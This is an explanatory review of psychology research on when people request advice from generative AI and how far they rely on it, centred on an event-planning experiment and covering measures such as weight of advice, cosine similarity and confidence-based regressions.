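# Who asks generative AI for advice and who relies on it: self-rated ability and attitudes as predictors

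## What requesting and relying on AI advice mean and how each is measured

In advice taking, a person making a decision gets another opinion and then uses or disregards it. Psychologists have long studied it with human advisers and now study it with generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that write text on request.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, including a dinner at home for close friends. Participants wrote their plans in an empty box and could click a button to see advice from an AI system. Those who clicked could paste all of the advice into the box, borrow a few ideas from it, or carry on as before.

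An *advice request* is the choice to see the AI's advice when seeing it is optional. *Reliance* is how far the advice shapes the person's final answer once they have seen it. In everyday speech, "she relies on ChatGPT" can mean that she uses it often or that she copies its output. People may request advice and then ignore it, or adopt advice they would not have requested but were shown anyway, so the factors that predict requests need not predict reliance.

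Reviews of research on advice distinguish between requesting it and relying on it. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) found that 68.5% of 143 articles dealt with how people use advice and only 29.4% with how they come to seek it. They also note that in most laboratory studies, participants cannot choose whether to receive advice. Much of what psychologists know about "taking advice" therefore concerns reliance. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for AI in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, discussing what leads people to solicit its advice separately from what leads them to use it.

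### Which experiments can observe what

People who can request AI advice may ask for it and use it, ask for it and ignore it, or not ask. In a fourth case, advice appears without a request, as AI summaries in search results do. Neither of the two common study designs covers all four cases.

| Case | Experiment with a request button | Experiment that shows advice to everyone, or to a random group |
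|---|---|---|
| Asks and uses | Observable | Not observable, since nobody asks |
| Asks and ignores | Observable | Not observable |
| Does not ask | Observable, but not what the person would have done with the advice | Not observable |
| Receives advice unasked | Not observable | Observable, along with how far the person uses it |

Colombatto and colleagues ran one experiment of each kind. In the second, they randomly chose which of the 300 participants received advice, and gave it to them on the second and third of four events. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also used both designs, asking difficult questions about films. In Studies 1 to 3, participants with access to an AI chose whether to consult it for each question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

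When people in an experiment click a button to request advice, researchers can measure reliance only among those who click. They can't tell how the others would have treated the advice, a problem known as selection. A rarer design avoids this by giving people advice they have just declined. Kämmer and colleagues mention one such experiment, from 2019.

### First estimate, advice, final estimate

Most measures of reliance come from a design called the judge-advisor system. The participant, as judge, gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, used this sequence with human advice and found that people gave more weight to their own opinion than to the adviser's, and that more knowledgeable people discounted the advice more. Researchers have applied the design to AI almost unchanged. For example, in *More Isn't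 Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made an either-or prediction about them, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again.

Everything depends on the first estimate. If a person's final answer matches the AI's, the match may come from influence or from coincidence, and a simple count of agreements cannot separate them, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out. For either-or questions, researchers can instead count how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, which gives the *switch fraction*. For numbers they use *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

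weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the host guesses that the dinner will cost $100, the AI estimates $180, and the host settles on $120. The host has moved $20 of the $80 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 20 / 80 = 0.25. A host who stays at $100 scores 0, one who settles on $140 scores 0.5, and one who adopts $180 scores 1. According to Kämmer and colleagues, people move about a third of the way toward a human adviser's estimate on average.

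If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and there is no score, even if the advice made the host much more confident. Scores can also fall above 1 or below 0. If a host starts at $100, is advised $102 and ends at $105, the score is 2.5. If the same host reacts against advice of $180 by dropping to $90, the score is −0.125.

Even when advice is numerical, measured reliance depends a good deal on how researchers trim and average their data. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes gaps of less than five units between first forecast and advice and limits the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. This gives average weights of 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert. A regression on the pooled rounds, in which large gaps count for more, gives weights of 0.65 and 0.55 for the same two AI advisers.

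### Measuring reliance in a written plan

When AI advice is a text such as a dinner plan, reliance can't be calculated by subtracting one answer from another, as it can with numbers. A host may take the AI's menu, reject its timetable and reword its shopping list, so reliance can vary from sentence to sentence within a single answer. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues argue that agreement counts and switch fractions fail for open-ended writing, and they propose measuring how similar or different two texts are. In the event-planning experiments, reliance also can't be measured as a change from a first plan, because participants wrote only one plan per event and those who received advice had it in front of them as they wrote.

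When software records the writing as it happens, researchers can count the AI's contribution directly. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) defines reliance as the share of characters in the final essay that the AI suggested. This measure largely or entirely misses AI ideas that the writer reworded. Colombatto and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares the finished plan with the advice as a whole.

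The method turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculates how closely the directions of the two vectors match. The simplest version counts words. For example, the AI's advice might be "choose menu, buy food" and the host might write "choose menu, order pizza".

| | choose | menu | buy | food | order | pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
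| Host's plan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To compute the cosine similarity, we multiply the two counts for each word and add up the results. Only "choose" and "menu" appear in both texts, so the sum is 2. We then divide this sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is √4 = 2 for both texts, so the cosine similarity is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5. Identical texts score 1 and texts with no word in common score 0.

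Word counts miss paraphrase. A host who writes "pick dishes, get groceries" has followed the advice in every respect but scores 0. Many researchers now use *embeddings* instead. A language model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) uses the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare each student's essay with the AI's responses during that student's writing session. Embeddings catch paraphrase, but they also rate two texts on the same subject as similar whether or not one influenced the other.

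Cosine similarity includes agreement that the person would have reached alone, since any two sensible dinner plans will mention food and guests. The judge-advisor design removes this agreement by collecting a first estimate. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) accounts for it with a baseline. The study's 47 participants wrote about a short story, sometimes with an AI suggestion on the screen and sometimes without, and for each task the researchers scored every text against the same suggestion. Texts by people who never saw the suggestion show how much similarity arises without any influence, and only similarity beyond that level suggests that the AI influenced the writer. People who saw a fully written suggestion produced texts more similar to it than people who did not see it. A similarity score therefore means little without a comparison group and a description of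 the vectors. For example, the host who wrote "pick dishes, get groceries" scores 0 with word counts but would score well above 0 with embeddings.

Colombatto and colleagues supply the comparison group but do not state how they turned plans and advice into vectors, so the word count above illustrates the principle but may not match their procedure. Their scores call for some caution because they describe plans that scored above 0.80 as verbatim copies, yet 5% of the plans by people who had declined the advice also scored above 0.80.

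### Reliance and appropriate reliance

None of these measures records whether the advice was good. *Appropriate reliance* means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Ten use only whether people end up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so someone who was right all along is counted as relying on the AI even if it changed nothing. Another ten also use the person's first answer. They count reliance on the AI when someone who was wrong switches to correct advice, and self-reliance when someone who was right rejects incorrect advice. They exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

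High reliance on AI can be inappropriate. Marcoccia and colleagues chose film questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In Study 2, when participants were not paid for accuracy, those with access to the AI consulted it on an average of 5.44 of the six questions and answered 10% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those without access.

Event planning has no single correct answer, but Colombatto and colleagues built in a partial test by deleting one important step from each piece of advice. They deleted the invitations from the dinner-party advice, so a participant who pasted it in whole would have had a very high reliance score but a plan that lacked this step.

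### The predictors and the statistics

Raees and Papangelis stress that trust in an AI is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. A person can report high trust without relying on the AI appropriately. The other self-reports that researchers use to predict behaviour are also distinct from the behaviour itself.

In psychology, *self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can do a particular thing, and it may be mistaken. *Task self-efficacy* is this belief about the task at hand. Colombatto and colleagues measured it with one question, "How good do you think you are at planning events?", on a scale from 1 to 7. *AI self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can use AI systems well, which is a separate skill from planning events. They measured it by asking people how good they thought they were at working with generative AI.

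*Attitudes toward generative AI* are ratings of the technology and of what it is like to use. Participants rated how good they thought AI was at planning events (*perceived AI capability*), how accurate and helpful its suggestions were in general, how comfortable they felt relying on it for important decisions, and whether they felt in control when using it. They gave all these ratings once, after the last event. Just before each event, they also rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI for that event.

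To connect ratings with behaviour, researchers fit a *regression*, an equation that predicts an outcome from one or more ratings. The *coefficient* of a rating, usually written B, is the difference in the predicted outcome between people one unit apart on that rating. Suppose the outcome is the percentage of events on which people ask for advice, and B for planning ability is −5. The equation then predicts five percentage points fewer requests from someone who rates themselves 6 than from someone who rates themselves 5. The size of B depends on the outcome's units. If the outcome ran from 0 to 1, as cosine similarity does, the same relationship would have a B of −0.05. A larger coefficient for requests than for reliance therefore doesn't by itself show that the rating is more strongly related to requests. B also doesn't show that raising a person's opinion of their own planning would make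 them ask less. A coefficient's p value is the chance of finding one at least that far from zero if no real association existed.

Because ratings overlap, one can be associated with requests for advice without making a *unique contribution*, which means adding to the prediction once the other ratings are in the equation. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, the 100 who think AI is capable ask it for advice on 90% of events, and the other 100 ask on 60%. Within each half, feeling comfortable with AI makes no difference. But 80 of the people who think AI is capable feel comfortable with it, compared with only 20 of the others, so comfortable people ask on an average of 84% of events and uncomfortable people on 66%. On its own, comfort looks like a good predictor. When both ratings are in the same equation, B is 30 for capability and zero for comfort, so comfort makes no unique contribution.

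The equation may also show no unique contribution from comfort or capability because the data contain too little information. It separates the two using people in whom they differ, and if there are few such people, a real contribution may go undetected. Colombatto and colleagues had this problem with two of their event-by-event ratings, confidence in the AI's information and confidence in working with the AI. The two ratings correlated at 0.77 before the task (1 is a perfect correlation), and the researchers combined them into one.

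## The event-planning experiment and what predicted requests

Colombatto and colleagues ran Study 1 in February and March 2024. They recruited 200 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to US census figures for age and gender. The average participant was 47 years old. The research began as a pilot project in Microsoft's *AI, Cognition and the Economy*, a programme that funds research on how generative AI affects thinking and work. Rintel and Tankelevitch work for Microsoft. The project aimed to study how people monitor their own thinking when they work with AI, so the design centres on confidence.

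### Study 1: advice on request

Each participant planned four events in random order: the dinner for close friends, a weekend camping trip, a one-day retreat for colleagues at a school, and an office open house to attract job candidates. For each event, they read a short description, rated their confidence, and then saw a screen with the box for their plan on the left and the offer of AI advice on the right. The researchers described the AI as "similar to ChatGPT" and told participants that it could make mistakes and that they could rely on it as much or as little as they wanted.

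To ask the AI for advice, participants clicked twice and waited two seconds. The first click displayed a prewritten question about which steps the AI would advise for organising the event, and the second sent it. Participants could not edit the question or ask a follow-up. The researchers had put the question to GPT-4 in advance, so everyone who asked about the camping trip got the same advice, either as bullet points or as continuous prose. Besides deleting invitations from the dinner advice, the researchers had removed transport from the camping advice, catering from the retreat advice and presentations from the open-house advice.

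The fixed question kept people's skill at prompting from affecting the advice they received. In everyday use, someone who writes good prompts may get better answers, and may ask more often and copy more as a result. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the fixed question may partly explain why people's confidence in working with AI contributed so little to the results.

The most complete plan for each event won $10. With 200 people competing, the prize was worth an average of five cents per person per event, so it was a weak incentive. But it rewarded completeness, and the AI's advice was long and detailed. Anyone who took the prize seriously had a reason to ask for the advice and keep most of it.

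The researchers replaced 11 people who failed an attention check and 13 who left at least two plans blank. They also dropped five blank plans by people who stayed in the sample, which left 795 plans.

### Study 2: advice by random assignment

Study 2 ran from August to October 2024 with 300 new valid participants. Of these, 146 were randomly assigned to receive advice on the two middle events, and the other 154 planned all four events alone. The advice always came as bullet points, and the researchers deleted two more steps from each answer, leaving three missing. They had planned to stop at 200 participants, but the main analysis was inconclusive, so they added another 100, as their preregistration (a public commitment made in advance) specified.

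Study 2 tested whether seeing advice changes people's confidence, and the advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. The study also shows how closely people follow advice they did not choose to see. Of the plans written with advice on the screen, 25% had a cosine similarity to it above 0.80, compared with 53% in Study 1, where people had asked for the advice.

Colombatto and colleagues take this gap as a sign that people who seek out advice are more likely to hand the whole task over to the AI. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in the format of the advice and in how many steps it left out, and these differences could also explain the gap.

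### The questions at the end

Three of the end-of-study questions, all on scales from 1 to 7, were about how good or helpful the AI was, and they are easy to confuse:

- how good AI systems are at planning events;
- how far AI systems can provide "accurate and helpful suggestions in general";
- how far the AI "helped you formulate better plans in the scenarios you worked on".

A professional caterer might rate the AI a 6 for planning events but a 2 for having helped, because the caterer's own plans were already good. The third question was also about the completed experiment, so people knew whether they had asked for advice when they answered it.

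Besides comfort and control, participants rated how important it was to be able to modify the AI's suggestions. The analysis also includes ratings of how difficult it was to get a helpful response and how much effort it took, though Colombatto and colleagues do not give the wording of those two questions.

### How often people asked

Participants requested advice on 81% of events, an average of 3.22 out of four. Of the 200 participants, 126 asked on every event, 16 never asked, and the other 58 asked on some events, averaging about 2.4 requests each.

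Sixty-nine participants had never used generative AI before the study. Sixteen people in the whole study never asked for advice, so at least 53 of the 69 new users clicked the button.

At least one other experiment with an optional AI found less use. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 US adults four short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message, with a chatbot below the answer box. People used the chatbot on 47% of tasks. Only 17.5% used it on all four, compared with 63% in the event-planning study, and 20.7% never used it, compared with 8%. Participants had to type or paste a prompt, and they could finish any of the tasks alone in under five minutes. Use rose from 38% on the easier versions of the tasks to 57% on the harder ones. The rate of requests was probably higher in the event-planning study partly because writing a full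 plan for a retreat is more work than any of these tasks, and partly because requesting advice took less effort than writing a prompt.

Because 126 people asked for advice the maximum number of times, the study can detect little difference among keen users. Someone who would have stopped asking after the fourth event has the same score as someone who would have kept going. Any link between the ratings and requests therefore mostly reflects the difference between the 126 who always asked and the 74 who went without advice at least once.

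### Which ratings predicted requests

Colombatto and colleagues calculated the percentage of events on which each person asked for advice. They then fitted one regression predicting this percentage from all ten ratings, so each result shows what one rating adds to the other nine.

| Rating | Unique contribution to requests |
|---|---|
| Own ability at planning events | B = −4.55, p < .001 |
| How far the AI helped in the experiment | B = 8.85, p = .001 |
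| How good AI is at planning events | p = .056 |
| Difficulty of getting a helpful response | p = .322 |
| Effort of getting a helpful response | p = .148 |
| Feeling in control when using AI | p = .175 |
| Accuracy and helpfulness of AI in general | p = .206 |
| Importance of being able to modify suggestions | p = .528 |
| Working with AI | p = .558 |
| Comfort relying on AI | p = .759 |

Only the first two ratings were statistically significant (p < .05). People who thought they were good at planning events asked for advice less often, and people who thought the AI had helped them asked more often. Testing ten ratings raises the chance of a false positive, but both p values are low enough that the results would remain significant after a strict correction.

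If B is the difference per scale point, the predicted share of events on which someone asks for advice is about 27 percentage points lower for a person who rates their own planning at 7, the top of the scale, than for one who rates it at 1, the bottom (6 × 4.55 = 27.3). With four events, that is roughly one fewer request. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.26 that gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 42 points. Between people who rate themselves 4 and 6, the predicted gap is nine points, or about a third of an event. For helpfulness, the predicted gap between ratings of 1 and 7 is 53 points, or about two events in four.

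The researchers do not report whether they standardised these ratings, that is, converted them from scale points to standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. They did standardise the event-level confidence ratings. If they also standardised the end-of-study ratings, B is the difference per standard deviation, and the gap between 1 and 7 depends on the spread. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, 1 and 7 would be four standard deviations apart, and the gap for planning ability would be 18 percentage points instead of 27.

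Partial correlations avoid this uncertainty because they do not depend on the units. A partial correlation is the correlation between a rating and requests after removing what the other nine ratings explain. It can be calculated from a coefficient's t value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. The t values are −3.60 for planning ability and 3.52 for helpfulness. If the regression includes all 200 people, the partial correlations are about −0.25 and 0.25, and each rating accounts for about 6% of the variation in requests that the other nine leave unexplained. Self-rated ability and perceived helpfulness are therefore modest predictors of about equal strength, even though one B is almost twice the size of the other.

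The rating of how good AI is at planning events had a p value of .056, which corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.14 in size. This is weaker than the 0.25 for perceived helpfulness, but not clearly different from it in a sample of 200. The two ratings also overlap in meaning, so the regression may not be able to separate them. The data therefore do not show that only perceived helpfulness matters.

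Colombatto and colleagues report p values but no coefficients for the eight ratings that missed the threshold, so readers can't tell whether a rating contributed almost nothing or the study measured its contribution too imprecisely to detect it. They chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.20, so they would often have missed weaker associations. Two of the eight, comfort relying on AI and views of AI's capabilities in general, were associated with more frequent requests when analyzed separately, but they stopped predicting requests once the model included participants' beliefs about their own ability and the AI's.

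Yu and colleagues also found that general attitudes go with use. At the end of their first study, they asked people how far they agreed with four optimistic statements about AI, such as that it will improve their lives. People who agreed more used the chatbot on more tasks, and each statement predicted use on its own. The researchers found no evidence for their prediction that people who enjoy thinking hard would use the chatbot less. They did not ask people how good they were at the tasks or how much the chatbot had helped, so their results do not show whether optimism about AI would still predict use after accounting for those beliefs.

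### Which ratings predicted reliance

Colombatto and colleagues repeated the analysis with reliance as the outcome. The 16 people who never asked for advice had no reliance to measure, which left 184. None of the ten ratings made a reliable unique contribution, and every p value was above .063. A person's opinion of their own planning had predicted whether they asked for advice, but it did not reliably predict how closely they followed it.

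Colombatto and colleagues do not name the rating with the lowest p value or give its coefficient. If that p value was close to .063, one rating came about as close to predicting reliance as the rating of the AI's planning ability came to predicting requests. The study therefore found two clear predictors of requests and no clear predictor of reliance, but it does not show that attitudes are unrelated to reliance. The researchers also do not report testing whether any rating predicts requests more strongly than it predicts reliance.

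Participants in Study 2 also answered questions about their beliefs. Because the study assigned advice at random, their answers could show whether attitudes predict reliance among people who had not chosen to receive advice. But the paper reports the ten-rating analysis only for Study 1.

### Usage frequency

People who used generative AI more often in daily life relied on the advice more (r = 0.16, p = .033) but were not significantly more likely to request it (r = 0.06, p = .400), which is the opposite of the pattern for the ratings. The p values fit samples of about 184 and 200 people, not the 131 who had used generative AI before, so the researchers seem to have counted people with no experience as the least frequent users.

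In their discussion, Colombatto and colleagues call reliance "highly correlated" with usage frequency. That is too strong, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reliance. It is also not clearly larger than the correlation between usage frequency and requests. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.02 to 0.30 for reliance and from −0.08 to 0.20 for requests. Another sample of this size could easily fail to reproduce the reversal.

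Colombatto and colleagues were surprised that frequent users did not ask for advice more often. They point to comments from participants who had never thought of using AI to plan an event, and suggest that habits from other tasks may not carry over to a new one. The button may also have made habit matter less, because everyone saw the same offer next to every plan. Outside the laboratory, frequent users are more likely to remember that AI could help and to have it open already.

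About 66% of participants in Study 1 had used generative AI by early 2024, when the data were collected. That year, 33% of US adults had ever used an AI chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Colombatto and colleagues released their paper in October 2025, more than a year and a half after collecting the data, and by February 2026 the share of US adults using chatbots had risen to 49%. The participants' level of experience with AI was therefore closer to that of the US public in 2026 than in 2024.

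### Demographics

Age, gender, education and employment explained very little. Men asked for advice slightly less often than women (B = −0.09, p = .045), a gap of nine percentage points if B is on a scale from 0 to 1, as it seems to be. The result is barely statistically significant, and because the researchers tested half a dozen characteristics against each behaviour, it could easily have arisen by chance. It also differs from the pattern in general use at the time. Pew Research Center found that 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot in 2024.

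Older participants asked a little less, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.12, p = .084). The age gap in everyday use was far wider. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024, 43% of US adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. The gap may have been smaller in the experiment partly because older people who take paid studies online are probably more at ease with computers than others their age. Employment sector was associated with requests overall (p = .021), but no two sectors differed reliably from each other. None of the demographic characteristics predicted reliance, including age (r = 0.00).

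### How the researchers interpret the results

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that requests depend more on people's overall beliefs about what AI can do, whereas reliance may depend more on how they judge the advice at the time. They caution that people gave these ratings after finishing the tasks, so the ratings may reflect passing impressions of the experiment as well as lasting attitudes.

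The paper's conclusion about requests mentions only beliefs about AI, although self-rated planning ability predicted requests just as strongly. The paper presents all of these person-level results as secondary analyses. Its main hypotheses concerned event-level confidence, which predicted both requests and reliance.

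## The view that one comparison of self and AI drives both behaviours

Event-level confidence predicted both requests and reliance, and the simplest explanation is that both depend on one comparison. Before planning the dinner, the host compares their own ability to plan it with the AI's. If they rate the AI higher, they ask for advice and keep most of it. If they rate themselves higher, they don't ask, and they would change little if they got advice anyway.

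The strongest argument for this view is that it would be sensible for people to decide both whether to ask the AI and how much to rely on it by comparing its accuracy with their own. Suppose a host's estimate of what a dinner will cost is typically off by $40 and the AI's by $20, and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate blend weights each estimate by one over its squared typical error. The AI's weight is then (1/20²) / (1/20² + 1/40²) = 0.8, and the blend is typically off by about $18. A caterer who is typically off by only $10 should give the AI a weight of 0.2, and the blend is then typically off by about $9. Asking the AI reduces the typical error by about $22 for the host but only about $1 for the caterer. The host should therefore ask and rely heavily on the answer, while the caterer has little reason to do either.

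People rarely know how large their errors are, so they have to go by confidence. According to *Humans and Algorithms Detecting Fake News* (2022), people are reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice, especially when they don't trust it to be better than they are.

### Plant operators, reminders and human advisers

The idea comes from research on industrial automation. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant either by hand or with automatic controllers. The plant sometimes developed faults, and the operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. They tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence. A model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in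 the use of the three controllers. Researchers on AI advice still cite a 1994 article by Lee and Moray, published under the same title, for this comparison.

Those percentages are high partly because the model includes each operator's bias. Models of this type also usually include what a person did a moment earlier, so some of the fit may come from habit. Switching on a controller also combines asking and relying in one act, because operators don't inspect its output and then decide how much to accept. Lee's experiments support the idea that people compare themselves with a machine, but they can't show that the comparison drives two separate behaviours.

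Research on reminders has the same limitation. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, analysed data from 363 people who dragged ten numbered circles, in sequence, to the bottom of a box, except for three that they had to remember to drag to other edges. At first they had to rely on memory, but later they could set reminders by moving the three circles next to the correct edges in advance. The researchers explained this strategy to one group and left the other to discover it. In both groups, people with less confidence in their unaided memory set more reminders (standardised coefficients of −0.21 and −0.38), even after the researchers accounted for how well each person had remembered.

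Experiments with advisers can separate asking for advice from using it. Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung (2021), in *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, gave 24 people 480 trials each. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots and rated their confidence. They gained five points for a correct answer and lost five for a wrong one. In half of the blocks, they could give up one point to hear a virtual adviser's opinion, spoken in a recorded human voice. In the other half, the opinion was free and played automatically on 80% of trials. The adviser was about ten percentage points more accurate than the participant.

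Confidence predicted both behaviours. The chance of asking fell from about 80% at the lowest levels of confidence to zero at the highest. When the adviser disagreed, participants changed their minds on 54% of trials in the least confident quarter, and on 34%, 20% and 11% in the next three. People who paid for advice more often also changed their minds more often when it was free (r = 0.66). This correlation is some of the best evidence that asking for advice and using it have a common cause, because the researchers measured use when participants had not chosen to receive the advice. With only 24 people, though, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.84.

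The same people asked for advice more often and used it more, but self-confidence may not be the common cause. Confidence helped to explain when a person asked, but people who were more confident on average did not ask significantly less often. It therefore did not explain why some people asked on 1% of trials and others on 79%. Differing opinions of the adviser could explain why the same people asked more and used more, but the researchers did not measure those opinions.

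Participants also used advice they had paid for more than free advice from the same adviser, even when their initial confidence was the same. Paying for advice, or choosing it, may therefore increase its influence, which a single comparison made beforehand would not explain. Participants also blended their own opinion with the adviser's less smoothly than they should under this view. When the adviser disagreed, they usually ignored the advice, lowered their confidence slightly, or switched answers with very little confidence in the new one.

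Low confidence does not always lead people to ask. In a similar task, participants who had no information about an adviser's reliability asked more often when they were confident, while those who already knew how reliable the adviser was asked more often when they were unsure. Asking when you are confident is a way to test the adviser, because one who contradicts an answer you are sure of is probably unreliable. Someone trying generative AI for the first time may likewise ask for advice they don't think they need.

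The findings that Baines and colleagues report for AI advisers broadly fit this view. In their review, overconfident people ask both human and AI advisers for less advice, and people who see an adviser as more expert ask for more advice and use more of it.

### Confidence event by event

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI each predicted both requests for advice and reliance on it. They standardised the event-level confidence ratings from Study 1, then fitted one regression for requests and another for reliance, with separate intercepts for each participant and each event.

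| | Requests | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in self | B = −1.68, p < .001 | B = −0.03, p < .001 |
| Confidence in the AI | B = 1.64, p < .001 | B = 0.02, p = .008 |
| Interaction between the two | p = .524 | p = .112 |

The two columns use different units. A request is a yes-or-no outcome, so its coefficients describe changes in the logarithm of the odds:

log odds of asking = starting level − 1.68 × (confidence in self) + 1.64 × (confidence in the AI)

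Suppose a host has a 90% chance of asking for advice on the dinner, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the host's self-confidence were one standard deviation higher, the odds would be multiplied by e^−1.68, or about 0.19, and would fall to about 1.7 to 1, a 63% chance of asking. The same difference in self-confidence would lower a 50% chance to 16%, but a 99% chance only to 95%.

If the first host's confidence in the AI were also one standard deviation higher, the chance of asking would return to about 90%. The two coefficients are almost equal in size and opposite in sign, so the difference between the two kinds of confidence matters, but their overall level hardly does. We would expect this if people subtract one from the other.

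The study found no clear sign of an interaction between self-confidence and confidence in the AI (p = .524), which also fits this view. If people thought about the AI's quality only when they doubted themselves, confidence in the AI would matter more at low self-confidence. However, the result doesn't rule out an interaction.

However, the same equation would also describe people who make no comparison. A confident host might ask less because planning the dinner alone is fun, and might ask more when the AI seems good because its answer could be interesting. If these two influences were about equally strong, the coefficients would look the same. The results show that both kinds of confidence are associated with asking for advice, but not that people weigh one against the other.

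The coefficients for reliance are differences in the cosine similarity between a host's plan and the advice. If a plan would have scored 0.80, a self-confidence rating one standard deviation higher predicts a score of 0.77. A change of four standard deviations, from very unsure to very sure, predicts a drop of only 0.12. Self-confidence can therefore make a large difference to whether the host asks for advice, but it is associated with only a slight difference in how closely the finished plan matches that advice.

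The link between self-confidence and reliance is stronger than its coefficient of −0.03 suggests, because the size of the coefficient depends on how widely the similarity scores vary. The t value of −4.71 corresponds to a partial correlation of roughly −0.24, about as strong as the person-level link between self-rated planning ability and requests. The partial correlation for confidence in the AI is about 0.11. Self-confidence may therefore matter more than confidence in the AI once people have seen the advice, though the researchers do not report testing the difference.

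Self-confidence could matter more than these figures suggest. Participants knew that AI advice would be available when they rated their confidence in planning each event, and some may have counted on it. Boldt and Gilbert found that once participants knew they could set reminders, those who expected to do better set more of them, probably because they were already counting on the reminders. If people in the event-planning study did the same, the negative link between confidence in their unaided planning and requests for advice would be stronger than the one the researchers measured.

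### The disagreement over chess

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, concluded that self-confidence, and not confidence in the AI, directs people's decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. They describe the procedure in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022). One hundred people solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned how good that move was. Then they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The AI's suggestions were 80% accurate in one half of the experiment and 20% accurate in the other, and the order varied between participants.

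Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because planning an event is more complex than solving a chess puzzle. A dinner plan must combine guests, timing and food, and the AI's long answer gives people plenty to judge. Lee and Moray's plant operators had many things to monitor and several goals to balance, and both kinds of confidence mattered there too. A chess puzzle has a single objective. The AI suggested a move without giving reasons, so players had little basis for an opinion of it.

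This explanation is plausible but untested, and the studies differ in other ways. The chess players received feedback on their final move after every puzzle, whereas the event planners never learned how good their plans were. Players who rejected the AI's suggestion learned whether their own move was good, but not necessarily whether the AI's would have been better. Feedback may therefore have taught many players more about themselves than about the AI, which could also explain why self-confidence mattered more.

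The two studies also disagree less than they first appear to. Chong and colleagues showed the AI's suggestion on every chess puzzle, so they measured only the use of advice. Their result should be compared with the result for reliance in the event-planning study, where self-confidence also had the clearer association. It contrasts more with that study's result for requests, where self-confidence and confidence in the AI had almost equal coefficients, but the chess study has no data on requests.

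In the chess study, participants often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes and ended up in what Chong and colleagues call a "vicious cycle" of relying on a poor AI. This fits the comparison view well. A player who follows a bad suggestion and takes the blame loses self-confidence, so the AI looks better by comparison even though the player has learned nothing good about it.

### Experiments that change confidence

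Ratings alone can't show that confidence affects whether people ask AI for advice or rely on it. An experienced camper may both feel confident about planning a camping trip and write an original plan because they already have a packing list. To separate the effects of confidence and experience, researchers have to change one without changing the other.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to improve the calibration of people's self-confidence, meaning how well it matches their accuracy. Someone with perfect calibration is right on 70% of the answers they feel 70% sure about. Participants predicted from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, and then gave a final answer.

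In a first study of 94 people, those with worse calibration made more errors both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The researchers then tested three ways to improve calibration without AI: asking people to think of reasons they might be wrong, inviting them to bet on their answers, and giving them feedback on their accuracy and confidence. Betting did not significantly improve calibration, but the other two methods did. Thinking of reasons was mentally demanding, so the researchers chose feedback for the main experiment.

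In that experiment, 57 people made 20 practice predictions with feedback before working with the AI, and 60 people did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the AI's answer. But when people in the trained group disagreed with the AI, they more often ended up with whichever answer had been given with more confidence. The comparison view predicts this. Calibration doesn't make people more or less confident overall, so it need not change how often they follow the AI, but it should change when they follow it.

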